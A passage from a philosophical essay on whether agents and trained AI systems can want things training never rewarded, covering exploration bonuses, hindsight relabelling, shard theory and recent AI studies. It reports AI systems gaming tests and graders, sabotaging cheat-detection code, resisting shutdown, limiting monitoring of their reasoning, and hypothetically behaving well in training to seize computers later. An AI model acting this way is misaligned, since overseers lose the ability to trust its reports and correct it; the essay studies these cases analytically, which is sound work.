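The agent wasn't trying to get anywhere on its first run, so the training version is literally true of it only if "pursuing" a goal includes reaching it by chance. Events follow the order Freud described, except that the agent gets its first reward by luck, whereas the baby is fed by someone. But this depends on how the engineers set the agent up.

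### High starting estimates

If the engineers start all the estimates at 1 instead of 0, the estimate for a step that brings no reward falls to 1 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1), or 0.95. The estimate for an untried step stays at 1, so the agent prefers untried steps. If it steps back from the middle of the corridor and gets nothing, it will step forward the next time it is there.

When this agent first reaches the end, the reward doesn't change its estimates. The estimate for the last step was already 1, and 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 1) is still 1. The reward only keeps that estimate from falling as the others do. So a value estimate doesn't have to be a record of past reward, and an agent can be as strongly drawn to something before its first reward as afterwards.

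It is less clear that the end of the corridor was the agent's goal. Any other untried step would have done as well, so by the test of the biscuit and the mango, the agent was pursuing untried steps in general. This tendency is much like the wish to "taste and try" that Hobbes described, and the agent didn't get it from any reward. Someone who accepts the training version can fairly answer that the agent didn't acquire the tendency at all, because the engineers put it there. But then the training version doesn't cover the goals an agent starts with.

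A reward learner can favour an action before its first reward without having a goal. Engineers usually start a neural network with random weights, so its first estimates are arbitrary and may lead it to favour one button over another. If it would keep pressing that button whatever happened, it doesn't have a goal in pressing it, just as a person who stutters doesn't stutter out of a desire to do so.

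### Novelty bonuses

Engineers can also encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the reward whenever the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation. A common formula is β / √N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in that situation and β sets the size of the bonus. If β is 0.2, the first visit earns 0.2, the fourth 0.1 and the hundredth 0.02. In the corridor with estimates starting at 0, the first step forward would be worth 0.1 immediately, while the agent is still far from the end.

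*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three signals of this kind. A novelty signal compares what the robot observes with what it remembers. A surprise signal measures how wrong the robot's predictions were. A competence signal measures how much the robot is improving at achieving a goal.

All three count as rewards because they make the behaviour that led to them more likely. An agent that seeks new places because they have earned it bonuses is therefore consistent with the training version. But the agent calculates these rewards itself, and it can keep earning them in a world that contains nothing its designers wanted it to find. Baldassarre and colleagues warn that a curious robot might break fragile objects, enter a forbidden room or search somebody's bag, which it could do even if nobody had ever rewarded it for looking in bags.

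The competence signal is the hardest case for the training version. Suppose a robot sets itself the goal of balancing a cup upside down on a bottle, and its designers measure competence by how close it gets. The robot earns reward for improving before it has ever balanced the cup, and the reward stops once it can balance the cup every time. Reward has shaped its behavior throughout, but it may never have earned any for the balanced cup itself.

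### Checkmate before the first win

A chess program can pursue checkmate without learning from rewards. Its designers write in the rules of the game and a test for whether the king is under attack with no legal move to save it. To find a checkmate in two moves, the program examines every reply to each of its possible first moves. It plays a first move if, after every reply, it has a second move that passes the test.

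A chess program can pursue checkmate in its first game. It has never won or reached checkmate, so it has neither prior satisfaction nor prior acquaintance with its goal. Its goal is specified by a description, as Andrew Wiles's was when he wanted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If the opponent blocks one line of attack, the program looks for another, and this sort of flexibility distinguishes a desire from a reflex.

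Other programs also receive their goals in writing. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys work on agents that store explicit beliefs about the world and explicit desires, which are descriptions of states they aim to bring about. An agent's intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing. In most of these systems, the designers also write the plans in advance. Such an agent has a stated desire the first time it runs, but it is a weaker example than the chess program because it may just be following instructions when it carries out a ready-made plan.

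Engineers can also write a goal into an agent that has already been trained. Suppose a robot spends a month learning to predict what happens when it moves things on a table, with no reward for any particular arrangement. An engineer then writes in the goal of having the red cup on the blue plate, and the robot uses its predictions to plan how to put the cup there. Pursuing this new goal has never brought the robot reward. A supporter of the training version can again say that the chess program never acquired its goal, since it had no training, but the robot was trained. The training version is therefore false of the robot, unless "acquires" means "acquires through reward", which would make the training version true by definition.

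### Learning from missed targets

The agent in the corridor reaches its reward by luck sooner or later, but in many problems luck would take far too long. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of bits, each 0 or 1. On every run the agent gets a random starting row and a random target row, and each action flips one bit. The agent receives −1 for every step on which the row doesn't match the target.

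The number of possible rows doubles with every extra bit, as *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 rows, so a random row matches the target about once in a million. An agent that never finds the target gets −1 whatever it does and has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues say that novelty bonuses and similar techniques don't help, because the agent already visits plenty of different rows and there are too many to explore.

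Their solution was to treat each failure as a success at something else. They compare it to a hockey player who shoots wide of the net and realises that the shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right. With four bits, a short run might go like this:

1. The agent starts at 0000 and its target is 1011.
2. It flips the second bit, which gives 0100, and then the fourth, which gives 0101. It has missed the target and received −1 each time.
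3. The program stores the run as it happened. It also stores a second copy in which the target was 0101 all along, so that the last step now earns 0 instead of −1.
4. The network learns from both copies. It takes the target as an input along with the current row, so it learns which bit to flip for a given target.

The second copy is legitimate because the target affects which bits the agent chooses to flip, but not what flipping them does.

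DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games, could solve this task with up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 with relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues also used relabelling to train a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up an object, and the policies worked on a real robot.

Researchers still use the method almost a decade later. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (Vazaios, 2025) combined it with the kind of search used by the game-playing program AlphaZero. The agent struggled to learn from rare rewards when it had too few relabelled runs, but too many made it forget past experiences and become less stable. In the 2020 paper, relabelling's performance also fell sharply as the number of dimensions grew in a version of the task where the agent moves through continuous space.

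Relabelled runs do contain reward, since the 0 at the end changes what the network will do in future, but the reward is for reaching a target the agent was not aiming at. The agent learns how to reach a place that may later become its goal, much as the rats learned where the salt was before they needed any.

The agent can also succeed at targets it has never reached, even by accident. With 50 bits there are more than a quadrillion possible targets, so almost every one it receives is new, and no earlier run ended there or was labelled with it. Training did reward the agent many times for matching whatever target it had, and one could reply that this is its real goal. But an agent with the target 1011 will not settle for 0101, so on this run it wants something narrower than to match some target or other. Training gave it a general ability to take on targets, but the experimenters supplied this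 particular one, which had no history of reward.

### Agents that set their own goals

Some recent agents choose their own targets. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, tools for reading and writing files and told it to propose a task whenever the user didn't supply one. Over several runs without user tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter, and several programs for recognising perfect numbers and squares. Nachkov and colleagues observe that these tasks are common in the text such models learn from.

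The model was very good at solving the tasks it set itself but poor at choosing them. It explored its files only if its instructions encouraged it to, and then it often reread the same ones. If it didn't record that it had finished a task, it set itself the same task on the next run. The study was informal and used a small model, so it is weak evidence of what stronger models would do.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tried a much stronger one, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7. They connected it to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen copies each spent thirty hours there with no assigned task and no score. Every hour the island reset, and each copy lost its working context but kept its notes.

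The agents set themselves many different goals. One hopped around a circle of eight cubes without touching the ground. Another drew a different figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Several worked out how to climb the Spire, the island's highest point, and eight recorded reaching it.

One agent claimed a record of fifty juggling cycles, then checked the timings and found that it had been catching the cube before the cube had travelled any distance. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. If its goal had been only to write down a success, the first record would have been enough. Unlike the tricked Olympic athlete, the agent found out that its goal was unfulfilled.

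During the thirty hours, the agents also learned things that were useful later. Cloos and colleagues gave them four set tasks and compared them with thirteen newcomers. When the task was to get objects onto the Spire, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 and the newcomers 3.5. The experienced agents did no better at building a single tall tower, and two of them did worse than every newcomer. One agent had noted, wrongly, that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and its towers got taller when the experimenters deleted the note. Six agents had discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the island's designers didn't know. The model's weights never changed, so all of this learning was in the agents' notes, and no reward signal guided what they wrote.

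However, these goals had outside influences. The agents had a file describing them as curious and easily bored, and the program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the file, but even those used a model that had already been trained extensively, presumably on many descriptions of people playing games and with many rewards for finishing tasks. So the circle of cubes is a new goal that nothing on the island rewarded, but it might still come from older habits that training had rewarded. The next section covers whether this is true of language models in general, as shard theory might suggest.

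### Does a new goal need an older motive?

Someone who accepts all these cases might still think that a new goal has to come from a motive the agent already has. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) attributes a view of this kind to Pezzulo and Castelfranchi's *The Symbol Detachment Problem* (2007). On this view, an agent forms a goal by evaluating an actual or imagined state of affairs in light of its drives or some other source of reward.

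An agent that can evaluate imagined states can form a goal it has never reached or been rewarded for. For example, a robot that needs to keep its battery charged might imagine its solar panel on a sunny windowsill and head for the window, even though it has never been in the sun.

The claim is very plausible for goals like this one, which the robot has as a means of charging its battery. It is harder to see how a motive gives rise to a new goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. In slides for a talk, Castelfranchi (2011) suggests that means can turn into ends and that pleasure and pain can create new motives.

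Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, offer a mathematical account. They regard a goal as an abstract description of what an underlying system of rewards or values already favours, and they argue that any reward function can take this form:

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e_c(c) + e_a(a)

The first of the reward's three terms is highest when f(a), the outcome of the agent's action, matches h(c), the goal it draws from its situation. The second depends only on the situation, and the third only on the action. In one experiment, the only reward came from how visually striking things were, and the learner came to treat objects as things to reach for with its hand. So a goal can develop from a reward that was not specific to that goal.

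But the formula turns goals into rewards as easily as it turns rewards into goals, so it doesn't show that rewards come first. Rolf and Asada start with a goal and work out the reward, then reverse the process. The chess program's designers gave it checkmate as a goal directly, and one could describe the program afterwards as rewarding itself for checkmate.

Botelho and colleagues reject the claim that a new goal needs an older motive. They begin with a program that they say has no motives because it only follows rules. One part of it, the executor, stacked three blocks in a fixed order from all 120 possible starting positions, without storing any description of a goal. A second part, the observer, recorded the runs and picked out the changeable facts that were true at the end of every one: block A was on B, B was on C, and nothing was on A. It then stored these facts as the program's goal.

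This resembles Russell's idea that an animal's purpose is whatever ends its restless activity. Using 120 endings is better than using one, since an accident such as a punch in the stomach is unlikely to end every run. But the method works only if every run ends in success, an assumption Botelho and colleagues state openly. If the executor had got stuck with all three blocks in the same wrong places every time, the observer would have identified getting stuck as the goal. The designers' idea of success is therefore built into the program, even though the program has no motive.

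Describing a goal is also different from having one. Botelho and colleagues accept this, and say that the program must adopt the goal by letting it guide the program's actions. They tested this step only briefly, by giving the goal and the observer's description of the available moves to a planning program, which then stacked the blocks with fewer wasted moves. The planner did not need an older motive to pursue the goal, so they are right in a limited sense. But the executor had already achieved this goal 120 times, so their program is not an example of pursuing a goal that had never been fulfilled.

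The relabelling agent is a better counterexample to Pezzulo and Castelfranchi. It takes on whatever target the experimenters give it, without first checking whether the target serves anything else it wants. They could reply that the experimenters imposed this goal and the agent didn't form it itself. Castelfranchi's slides do list goals "written from outside" separately from goals that an agent adopts, and *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* treats self-interested adoption as part of what gives an agent control over its own goals. On this reading, the claim is about what makes an agent autonomous, and it may well be true, since an agent that took on every goal it was given would be controlled by whoever gave it the latest one.

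Even if the claim is true, it does not support the view that a desire requires prior satisfaction. If every goal an agent forms comes from an older motive, the agent's oldest motive must have come from somewhere else. Castelfranchi's list starts with motives that evolution or a designer supplied, and an agent can act on one of those before that motive has ever been satisfied.

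## Whether trained AI systems want only what training rewarded

Engineers can write the goal of checkmate into a chess program, but they cannot write honesty directly into a large neural network. They train the network and then find out what it pursues. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how training produces goals. They focused mainly on human values, but the overview *Shard Theory* applies the account to anything that learns from reward, including AI systems. The overview comes close to arguing that trained systems want only what training rewarded.

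### The baby and the juice

According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner then worked, Pope and Turner think a value is an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and certain situations activate. They call this influence a shard.

Their best-known example is a baby that likes juice. Some juice gets into the baby's mouth, and the sugar triggers an inborn reward signal. The signal strengthens whatever the baby's brain was doing just before, such as reaching for the pouch in front of it. Later rewards strengthen turning round to look for the pouch, and eventually thinking about where it might be. The baby ends up with habits and thoughts that lead it to juice from many starting points.

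The general argument goes roughly like this:

1. A reward strengthens the computations that ran shortly before it.
2. A reward does not strengthen a computation that did not run before it.
3. So training builds up computations that ran before rewards.
4. Most of these ran before rewards because they helped to bring about whatever triggered the reward.
5. So learned values mostly steer an agent towards the kinds of things that triggered rewards in the past.

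On this account, the baby wants juice but need not want the reward signal, which it may never have thought about. Shard theorists therefore reject the common idea that an agent trained by reward must seek reward.

Turner's conclusion is weaker than the training version, which allows no exceptions. He says only that values "often" steer towards what reinforced them. He suggests, for example, that someone who tests positive for COVID and has to isolate alone might become reluctant to take another test. That reluctance doesn't steer the person towards any past reward.

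The fourth step also allows for accidents. If the baby happened to be kicking its legs whenever it reached for the juice, the reward would strengthen the kicking too, although kicking never helped it get the juice. An agent could likewise acquire a goal because it happened to be pursuing that goal before a reward, even though the pursuit did not cause the reward.

The second step is too strong as it stands. In one of the simplest methods of learning from reward, the rule is

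change in weights = α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more probable. As before, r is the reward and α the learning rate. The action in the formula is the one the agent took, so a positive reward strengthens what the agent did. But the probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose an agent is equally likely to press either of two buttons, each with its own weight, and α is 0.5. It presses the left button and receives −1. The probability that it will press the right button next time rises from 50% to about 62%, although it has never pressed it.

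This shows that training can make a behaviour more likely even if the agent has never performed it, although the change does not give the agent a goal. In a large network the effect can be much wider, because thousands of behaviours depend on the same weights.

### Desires that are hard to trace to rewards

Critics of shard theory point out that people fear death, although nobody who fears it has ever died. A shard theorist can reply that people learn to avoid falling, choking and pain by experiencing them, and later learn that these things can kill. Death would also prevent people from getting anything else they want, so they have reason to avoid it for the sake of their other goals. This explains why a cyclist wears a helmet, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why somebody would dread dying peacefully in her sleep at ninety-five, when she has few plans left.

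The fear of death might instead be inborn. Pope and Turner doubt this because they think people learn the concept of death and its location varies between brains, so the genes that wire the brain before birth cannot link it to fear. That is a good argument about abstract concepts like death, but it does not apply to things like loud noises, which the ears and brainstem can detect without a learned concept.

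The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that many human values are partly heritable. Turner answers that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, although the genome is unlikely to encode any mathematics. Genes could affect what people come to value by affecting how they learn, so the heritability of values does not settle whether the genome encodes them.

*Shard theory: is it true for humans*, a critique based on psychology and neuroscience, objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences on what people value. For instance, a child who loves juice may refuse a glass because her father says it has gone off. She hasn't tasted it, so no bad taste has weakened her liking. The shard theorist can reply that earlier bad tastes and trusted warnings shaped her behaviour. That's plausible here, but such replies rely less on rewards for wanting the thing and more on what the child understands.

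#### Rewards for having a thought

Steven Byrnes gives understanding a larger role. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he imagines an agent who starts with no desires and a demon who can edit them. The demon, which represents the learning rule in a real system, sees the reward signal but doesn't understand the world. If something the agent rates at 10 points brings −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

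The demon's edits apply to concepts in the agent's model of the world, so the agent can use those concepts in plans she has never tried. For example, a child who likes juice and has just learned what a freezer does may want to freeze juice into an ice lolly, even though no ice lolly has ever rewarded her.

The demon also stops editing once the agent's desires predict her rewards correctly. Byrnes gives the example of someone who learns as a child that sweets are good, and years later that eating them produces certain signals in the brain. She does not automatically come to want the signals, because the thought of sweets already predicts the reward and there is nothing to correct. This is a better reason than Pope and Turner's juice story to think that an agent need not want reward itself, although Byrnes thinks an agent might come to want it to some extent.

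Byrnes suggests that when the body is low on salt, the brainstem sends a reward for the mere idea of eating a salty cracker, before the cracker is eaten. All of shard theory's premises could therefore be true of rats that are short of salt for the first time. A reward strengthens their interest in salt, even though salt has never relieved a shortage for them. So a theory can hold that every desire depends on earlier reward without implying that every desire depends on earlier satisfaction.

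#### Goals that change on reflection

Turner has proposed a way to train an AI system to value diamonds by rewarding it for getting to them. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that a robot trained only on diamonds would never learn to think very well. If its trainers also gave it tasks that require thought, the rewards for those tasks would strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or saving memory. He adds that even its interest in diamonds might be an interest in glittering stones.

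Soares worries mainly about what such a system would do once it became clever enough to notice that its goals conflict. People face this problem too. A woman may care a great deal about a hungry child in front of her and very little about one in another country. If she thinks about it, she may decide to care about both, or she could decide that her concern for the nearby child was sentimental. Her original feelings do not determine which she will choose.

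Turner replies that people's values lead them to preserve those values. Someone who loves his children would refuse to let anybody remove that love, and most people keep many different values instead of ending up with only one. But people can't edit their own minds very much, so their history is weak evidence about systems that can.

The training version is only a claim about where goals come from, so a goal that disappears on reflection is no problem for it, but a goal that first appears on reflection could be. Suppose a system that has always been rewarded for helping the user in front of it concludes on reflection that it should help strangers equally. If it then turns down a chance to help the user in order to help strangers, it wants something that its training never rewarded. A defender would have to call the new concern a generalisation of the old one, and the same answer comes up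 repeatedly with language models.

### What language models learn before any reward

A language model such as GPT-4 gets most of its abilities from predicting text. The rule for this looks almost the same as the one above:

change in weights = α × ∇ log π(y | s)

The rule has no reward term, and y is the word that came next in the text. The trainers supply that word, and the rule makes the model more likely to produce it even if the model has never produced it before. Shard theory's second step therefore does not apply to this stage. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a certain answer, learning from reward alone would usually need about a million tries before it could strengthen that answer, while one example in a text strengthens it immediately.

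If a correct prediction counts as a reward, the claim that trained AI systems want only what training rewarded would be much less interesting. A language model learns to predict the words of misers, saints and murderers in its training text, so training would have rewarded nearly every goal that anyone has written about.

Pope does not think that training on prediction gives a model the goal of predicting. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), he says that if GPT-4 ever has goals, they don't include minimising its prediction error, unless somebody prompts it very oddly. He also thinks that human values consist partly of expectations about what people do. Asked how to get somebody's mother out of a burning building, most people think of firefighters carrying her out, without having to consider and reject an explosion that throws her body clear. On this view, predicting text written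 by people could teach a model a good deal about what to pursue before anyone rewards it.

The training text mostly describes other people's satisfactions. A model reads about many thirsty travellers who find a well, and learns what they say and do next, but it never drinks. Hobbes thought that people could acquire an appetite for oysters by watching somebody else enjoy them, and a language model's contact with most things is at best secondhand in this way.

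Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns from text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. The longer post on *the persona selection model* notes that assistants seem to get frustrated with difficult tasks although nobody explicitly trained them to. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that its model Claude told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic probably never rewarded Claude for delivering snacks, but Claude had read about many friendly human colleagues, who might well say such a thing.

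When a model seems to want something unexpected, it may have acquired a new goal, be extending a goal that training rewarded, or be playing a part it learned from text. It may also not want anything. The blazer example is a good reason to take this last possibility seriously, because Claude had no body and couldn't have worn one.

### A little bad code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Afterwards the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training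 examples said that the insecure code was for a security course.

The code was nearly the same in both sets of examples, so it can't explain the difference. A natural explanation is that the first set portrays someone who secretly harms the people he is helping, and the model learns to be that sort of person, while the second set portrays a teacher. If so, the dictators come from a role that the model learned from text, and the insecure code brought out that role.

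Nadaf tested a version of this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model. Before any harmful training, the model processed the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity reflected how it represented the speaker. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport.

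Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout harmful training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to a model with no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. So harmful training seems to have used something already in the model.

The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, so it may have blocked learning more generally. In Nadaf's own runs, the models trained on educational code gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained on insecure code, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. The model had also already been trained as an assistant, so the directions might have come from that training and not from the original text.

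#### How far a character spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the spread of such behaviour is fairly regular. They compared how often a model showed a trained character in the subject it was trained on with how often it did so in other subjects. Across two families of models and many training settings, the results lay close to a line of the form

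Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal curve's cumulative distribution, and a and b set the line's height and slope. Suppose a is −1 and b is 0.8. A model that shows the character in half of its answers on the trained subject will then show it in about 16% of its answers elsewhere. If the first figure rises to 90%, the second rises to about 51%.

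Training for longer or at a different learning rate mostly moved a model along the same line. Changing which layers could learn sometimes changed the slope. When only the later layers were trained, a model could still learn unsafe behaviour well in one subject but showed it less in others. If b fell to 0.4 in the example above, a 90% rate in the trained subject would correspond to only 31% elsewhere. Two networks trained on the same examples can therefore end up with different dispositions, so knowing what a system's training reinforced is not enough to predict what it will do in new situations.

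Earlier training can also affect where a learned behaviour appears. In experiments reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained models to behave in some way only after a particular opening instruction. The behaviour spread more widely to conversations without that instruction if the models had first been trained on another task with no such instruction. Shard theorists expect a learned influence to be active mainly in situations like the ones that reinforced it, but these results suggest that unrelated training can change which situations count as alike.

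None of this shows that the models wanted anything. Praising a dictator in a single answer takes no persistence, and a model that does so might not try to help a dictator.

### Cheating on tests

In the code experiments, trainers supplied the answers, so the models were not strictly learning from reward. Other researchers have studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to test. For example, a model may alter a program's tests so that the program passes.

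*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, describes training several models on about a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks such as writing a poem. The models went on to cheat in new ways. They preferred graders who knew less, and when allowed to write their own scoring rule, they wrote one that gave them high marks. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, also said it would like to rule as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down.

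Choosing an ignorant grader seems to extend what the examples taught, because it is another way to score well without doing the work. By the test of the biscuit and the mango, the models wanted high marks and would accept any way of getting them. The dictatorship is harder to explain this way, because it wouldn't raise a poem's score. The most likely source is text about the kind of character who cheats.

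In Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat. When the researchers later asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, although they had not rewarded sabotage in training.

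The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It cheated just as readily, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Shard theory can explain this rather well. The model was rewarded for cheating in both cases, but the computations that led it to cheat may have been different. It was doing something it took to be forbidden when it had no permission, but was doing as it was told once cheating was allowed. The reward strengthened whichever computation had produced the cheating.

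But that explanation makes the training version hard to test. If one rewarded action can strengthen either obedience or defiance, an observer who sees only the action and the reward can't tell which goal training rewarded. She has to look inside the network or infer the goal from what the model does later, and some rewarded goal will always fit that later behavior.

#### A bias that training never rewarded

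The experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, comes closer to a proper test, because the researchers decided in advance what to leave out. They invented 52 biases in the programs that grade AI answers. One was that graders like recipes with chocolate in them, even where chocolate does not belong. The experiment went as follows:

1. They trained a model on invented documents describing all 52 biases.
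2. They trained it to exploit 47 of them.
3. They tested it on the other five, and it exploited those too.

The model had read that graders favour certain things, but training had never reinforced it for supplying those five. This behaviour was new, and the model apparently arrived at it by combining a fact from the documents with an aim of pleasing graders.

Probably none of these five is a new goal in the sense that matters here. If the model put chocolate in a recipe only because it thought graders liked it, chocolate was a means, like a painkiller to someone who has just heard that it stops headaches. The end was a high grade, and training had repeatedly reinforced pursuing it. The five cases therefore don't refute the training version, which covers only goals that an agent pursues for their own sake.

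One could check whether the model includes chocolate only to please graders by giving it a new document saying that graders have stopped liking chocolate. If it left chocolate out from then on, it had only wanted to please the graders. If it kept putting chocolate in, the habit had become independent of its original purpose.

This experiment gives better evidence of something like a desire than the others do, because the model's behaviour depended on what it believed would work, as the careful version of the action-based theory requires. A model that gives a nasty answer about dictators does not meet that condition.

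### Models that say they are conscious

*Consciousness Cluster*, a 2026 study, provides the clearest case of preferences that were missing from the training examples. GPT-4.1 normally denies that it is conscious. The researchers trained it on 600 short questions and answers in which it says it is a conscious AI with feelings, then asked about 20 other preferences that did not appear in those examples.

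The model now said that it wanted a lasting memory and deserved moral consideration, and sometimes that it was sad about being shut down. It expressed dislike of people monitoring its reasoning. When a simulated user invited it to contribute to a proposal for such monitoring, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring. The researchers saw no clear change in the views it expressed about having a physical body or about people testing it with hostile prompts.

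The claim to be conscious, rather than the short, unnatural format of the training answers, seems to have changed the model's preferences. James Chua, one of the researchers, says they also trained a model to say that it was not conscious, in answers of the same short format, and its preferences hardly changed. The claim to be conscious had less effect on two other models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports a related experiment in which the effects of training a model to talk about its inner life also varied with the model.

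No training example reinforced disliking shutdown, so the training version seems to be false if the model really had this preference. Calling the preference an extension of a rewarded goal is not very convincing, because saying "I have feelings" serves no goal that avoiding shutdown would serve better. The preferences look much more like part of a role. Conscious beings in books and films usually want to go on living and to keep their thoughts private, so a model that has learned to speak as one would be expected to say the same. When the researchers told a GPT-4.1 without this training to act as if it were conscious, its preferences shifted in the same way, and by more.

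The model's behaviour gives less reason to think that it wanted these things. It acted on its stated preferences only when the researchers invited it to, and it still helped with tasks it said it disliked. A man who says he hates his job may be telling the truth even if he turns up every morning because he needs the money. It is less obvious what the model would gain by complying, although it could have a stronger preference for being helpful.

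#### Feelings and choices

Whether models feel anything is a separate question from whether they want anything, and the evidence about feeling is mixed. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) reports that several openly available models deny being sentient, and that tools for detecting falsehoods in a model's internal activity suggest the models believe their denials. But *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models claimed to have experiences more often when researchers suppressed internal features linked to deception and role-play, which counts against the view that such claims are only role-play. Both studies rely on a model's words and on imperfect ways of reading its internal activity, and neither could show that a model has felt satisfaction.

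Choices are better evidence of desire. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) recommends comparing what a model says it prefers with what it does. Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that Claude consistently avoids harmful tasks and chooses helpful ones when it has the option. Anthropic trains Claude to do both, so these choices fit the training version well.

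Fish also found that certain conversations drift strongly towards mystical subjects. It seems unlikely that anyone set out to reward this. It might be an effect of rewarding warmth and agreement, with each friendly reply prompting a slightly more rapturous one. A drift like that needn't involve a desire. If Claude steered back to mysticism in different ways each time someone changed the subject, there would be more reason to say that it wanted to talk about mysticism.

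### Motives that earn rewards without being fulfilled

In *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris offer a general way to predict what trained systems want. They treat training as a kind of selection, in which a motive gains influence over a system's behaviour if training reinforces the actions it produces. The result also depends on how likely each motive was to arise in the network in the first place.

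Many different motives could produce the same successful behaviour. One model might write good code because it wants to help the user, and another because it wants a high score. A third might want something it can get only after training, such as control of a company's computers, and write good code now so that its trainers don't change it. Training would reinforce all three equally, since the reward depends on what they do.

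The last of these models wanted control of the computers, which led it to write good code, which was rewarded. Pursuing the goal therefore led to reward in training, as the training version requires. Yet the model has never had control of any computers, and it may never have come close. So even if the training version is true, a system can want things it has never had.

The selection model does not predict how often such motives arise, and a plan that must wait until after training needs considerable foresight. But the model explains why we can't rule them out by looking at past rewards. The training version would exclude only goals that made the system do badly, or that had no effect on its behaviour until training was over. Even those could survive if they came along with something useful, as the baby's kicking did.

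### Goals given in a prompt

A prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, can give the model a goal without changing its weights. Suppose somebody tells an AI assistant to find a hotel in a village that never appeared in its training data. If the first website is down, the assistant tries another, and if the hotel is full, it looks for a guest house nearby. The assistant is flexibly pursuing a particular goal that it was never rewarded for pursuing.

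The assistant is like the agent in the last section that received a new row of bits to match. Training rewarded it for following instructions, and the user supplied this one. To test whether the assistant wants the room for its own sake, the user could cancel the trip halfway through the search. If the assistant stops looking, the room was a means to doing as the user asked. A well-trained assistant should stop, so most prompted goals are not counterexamples to the training version. An assistant that booked the room anyway would be a much better counterexample.

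Prompts that assign a character are harder to assess. *Consciousness Cluster* also tested a template for AI agents that tells the model that it is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". The model may only be playing a part, like an actor playing Macbeth who says he wants the crown but will not murder anyone for it. But the actor has a life outside the play. If a model plays its character all day with access to email and a bank account, and the character does what it can to avoid being replaced, then on the action-based theory the model wants to avoid being replaced for as long as the prompt is there. Deleting the prompt would end the desire, but it would still have been a desire, just as hunger is a desire even though it ends after a meal.
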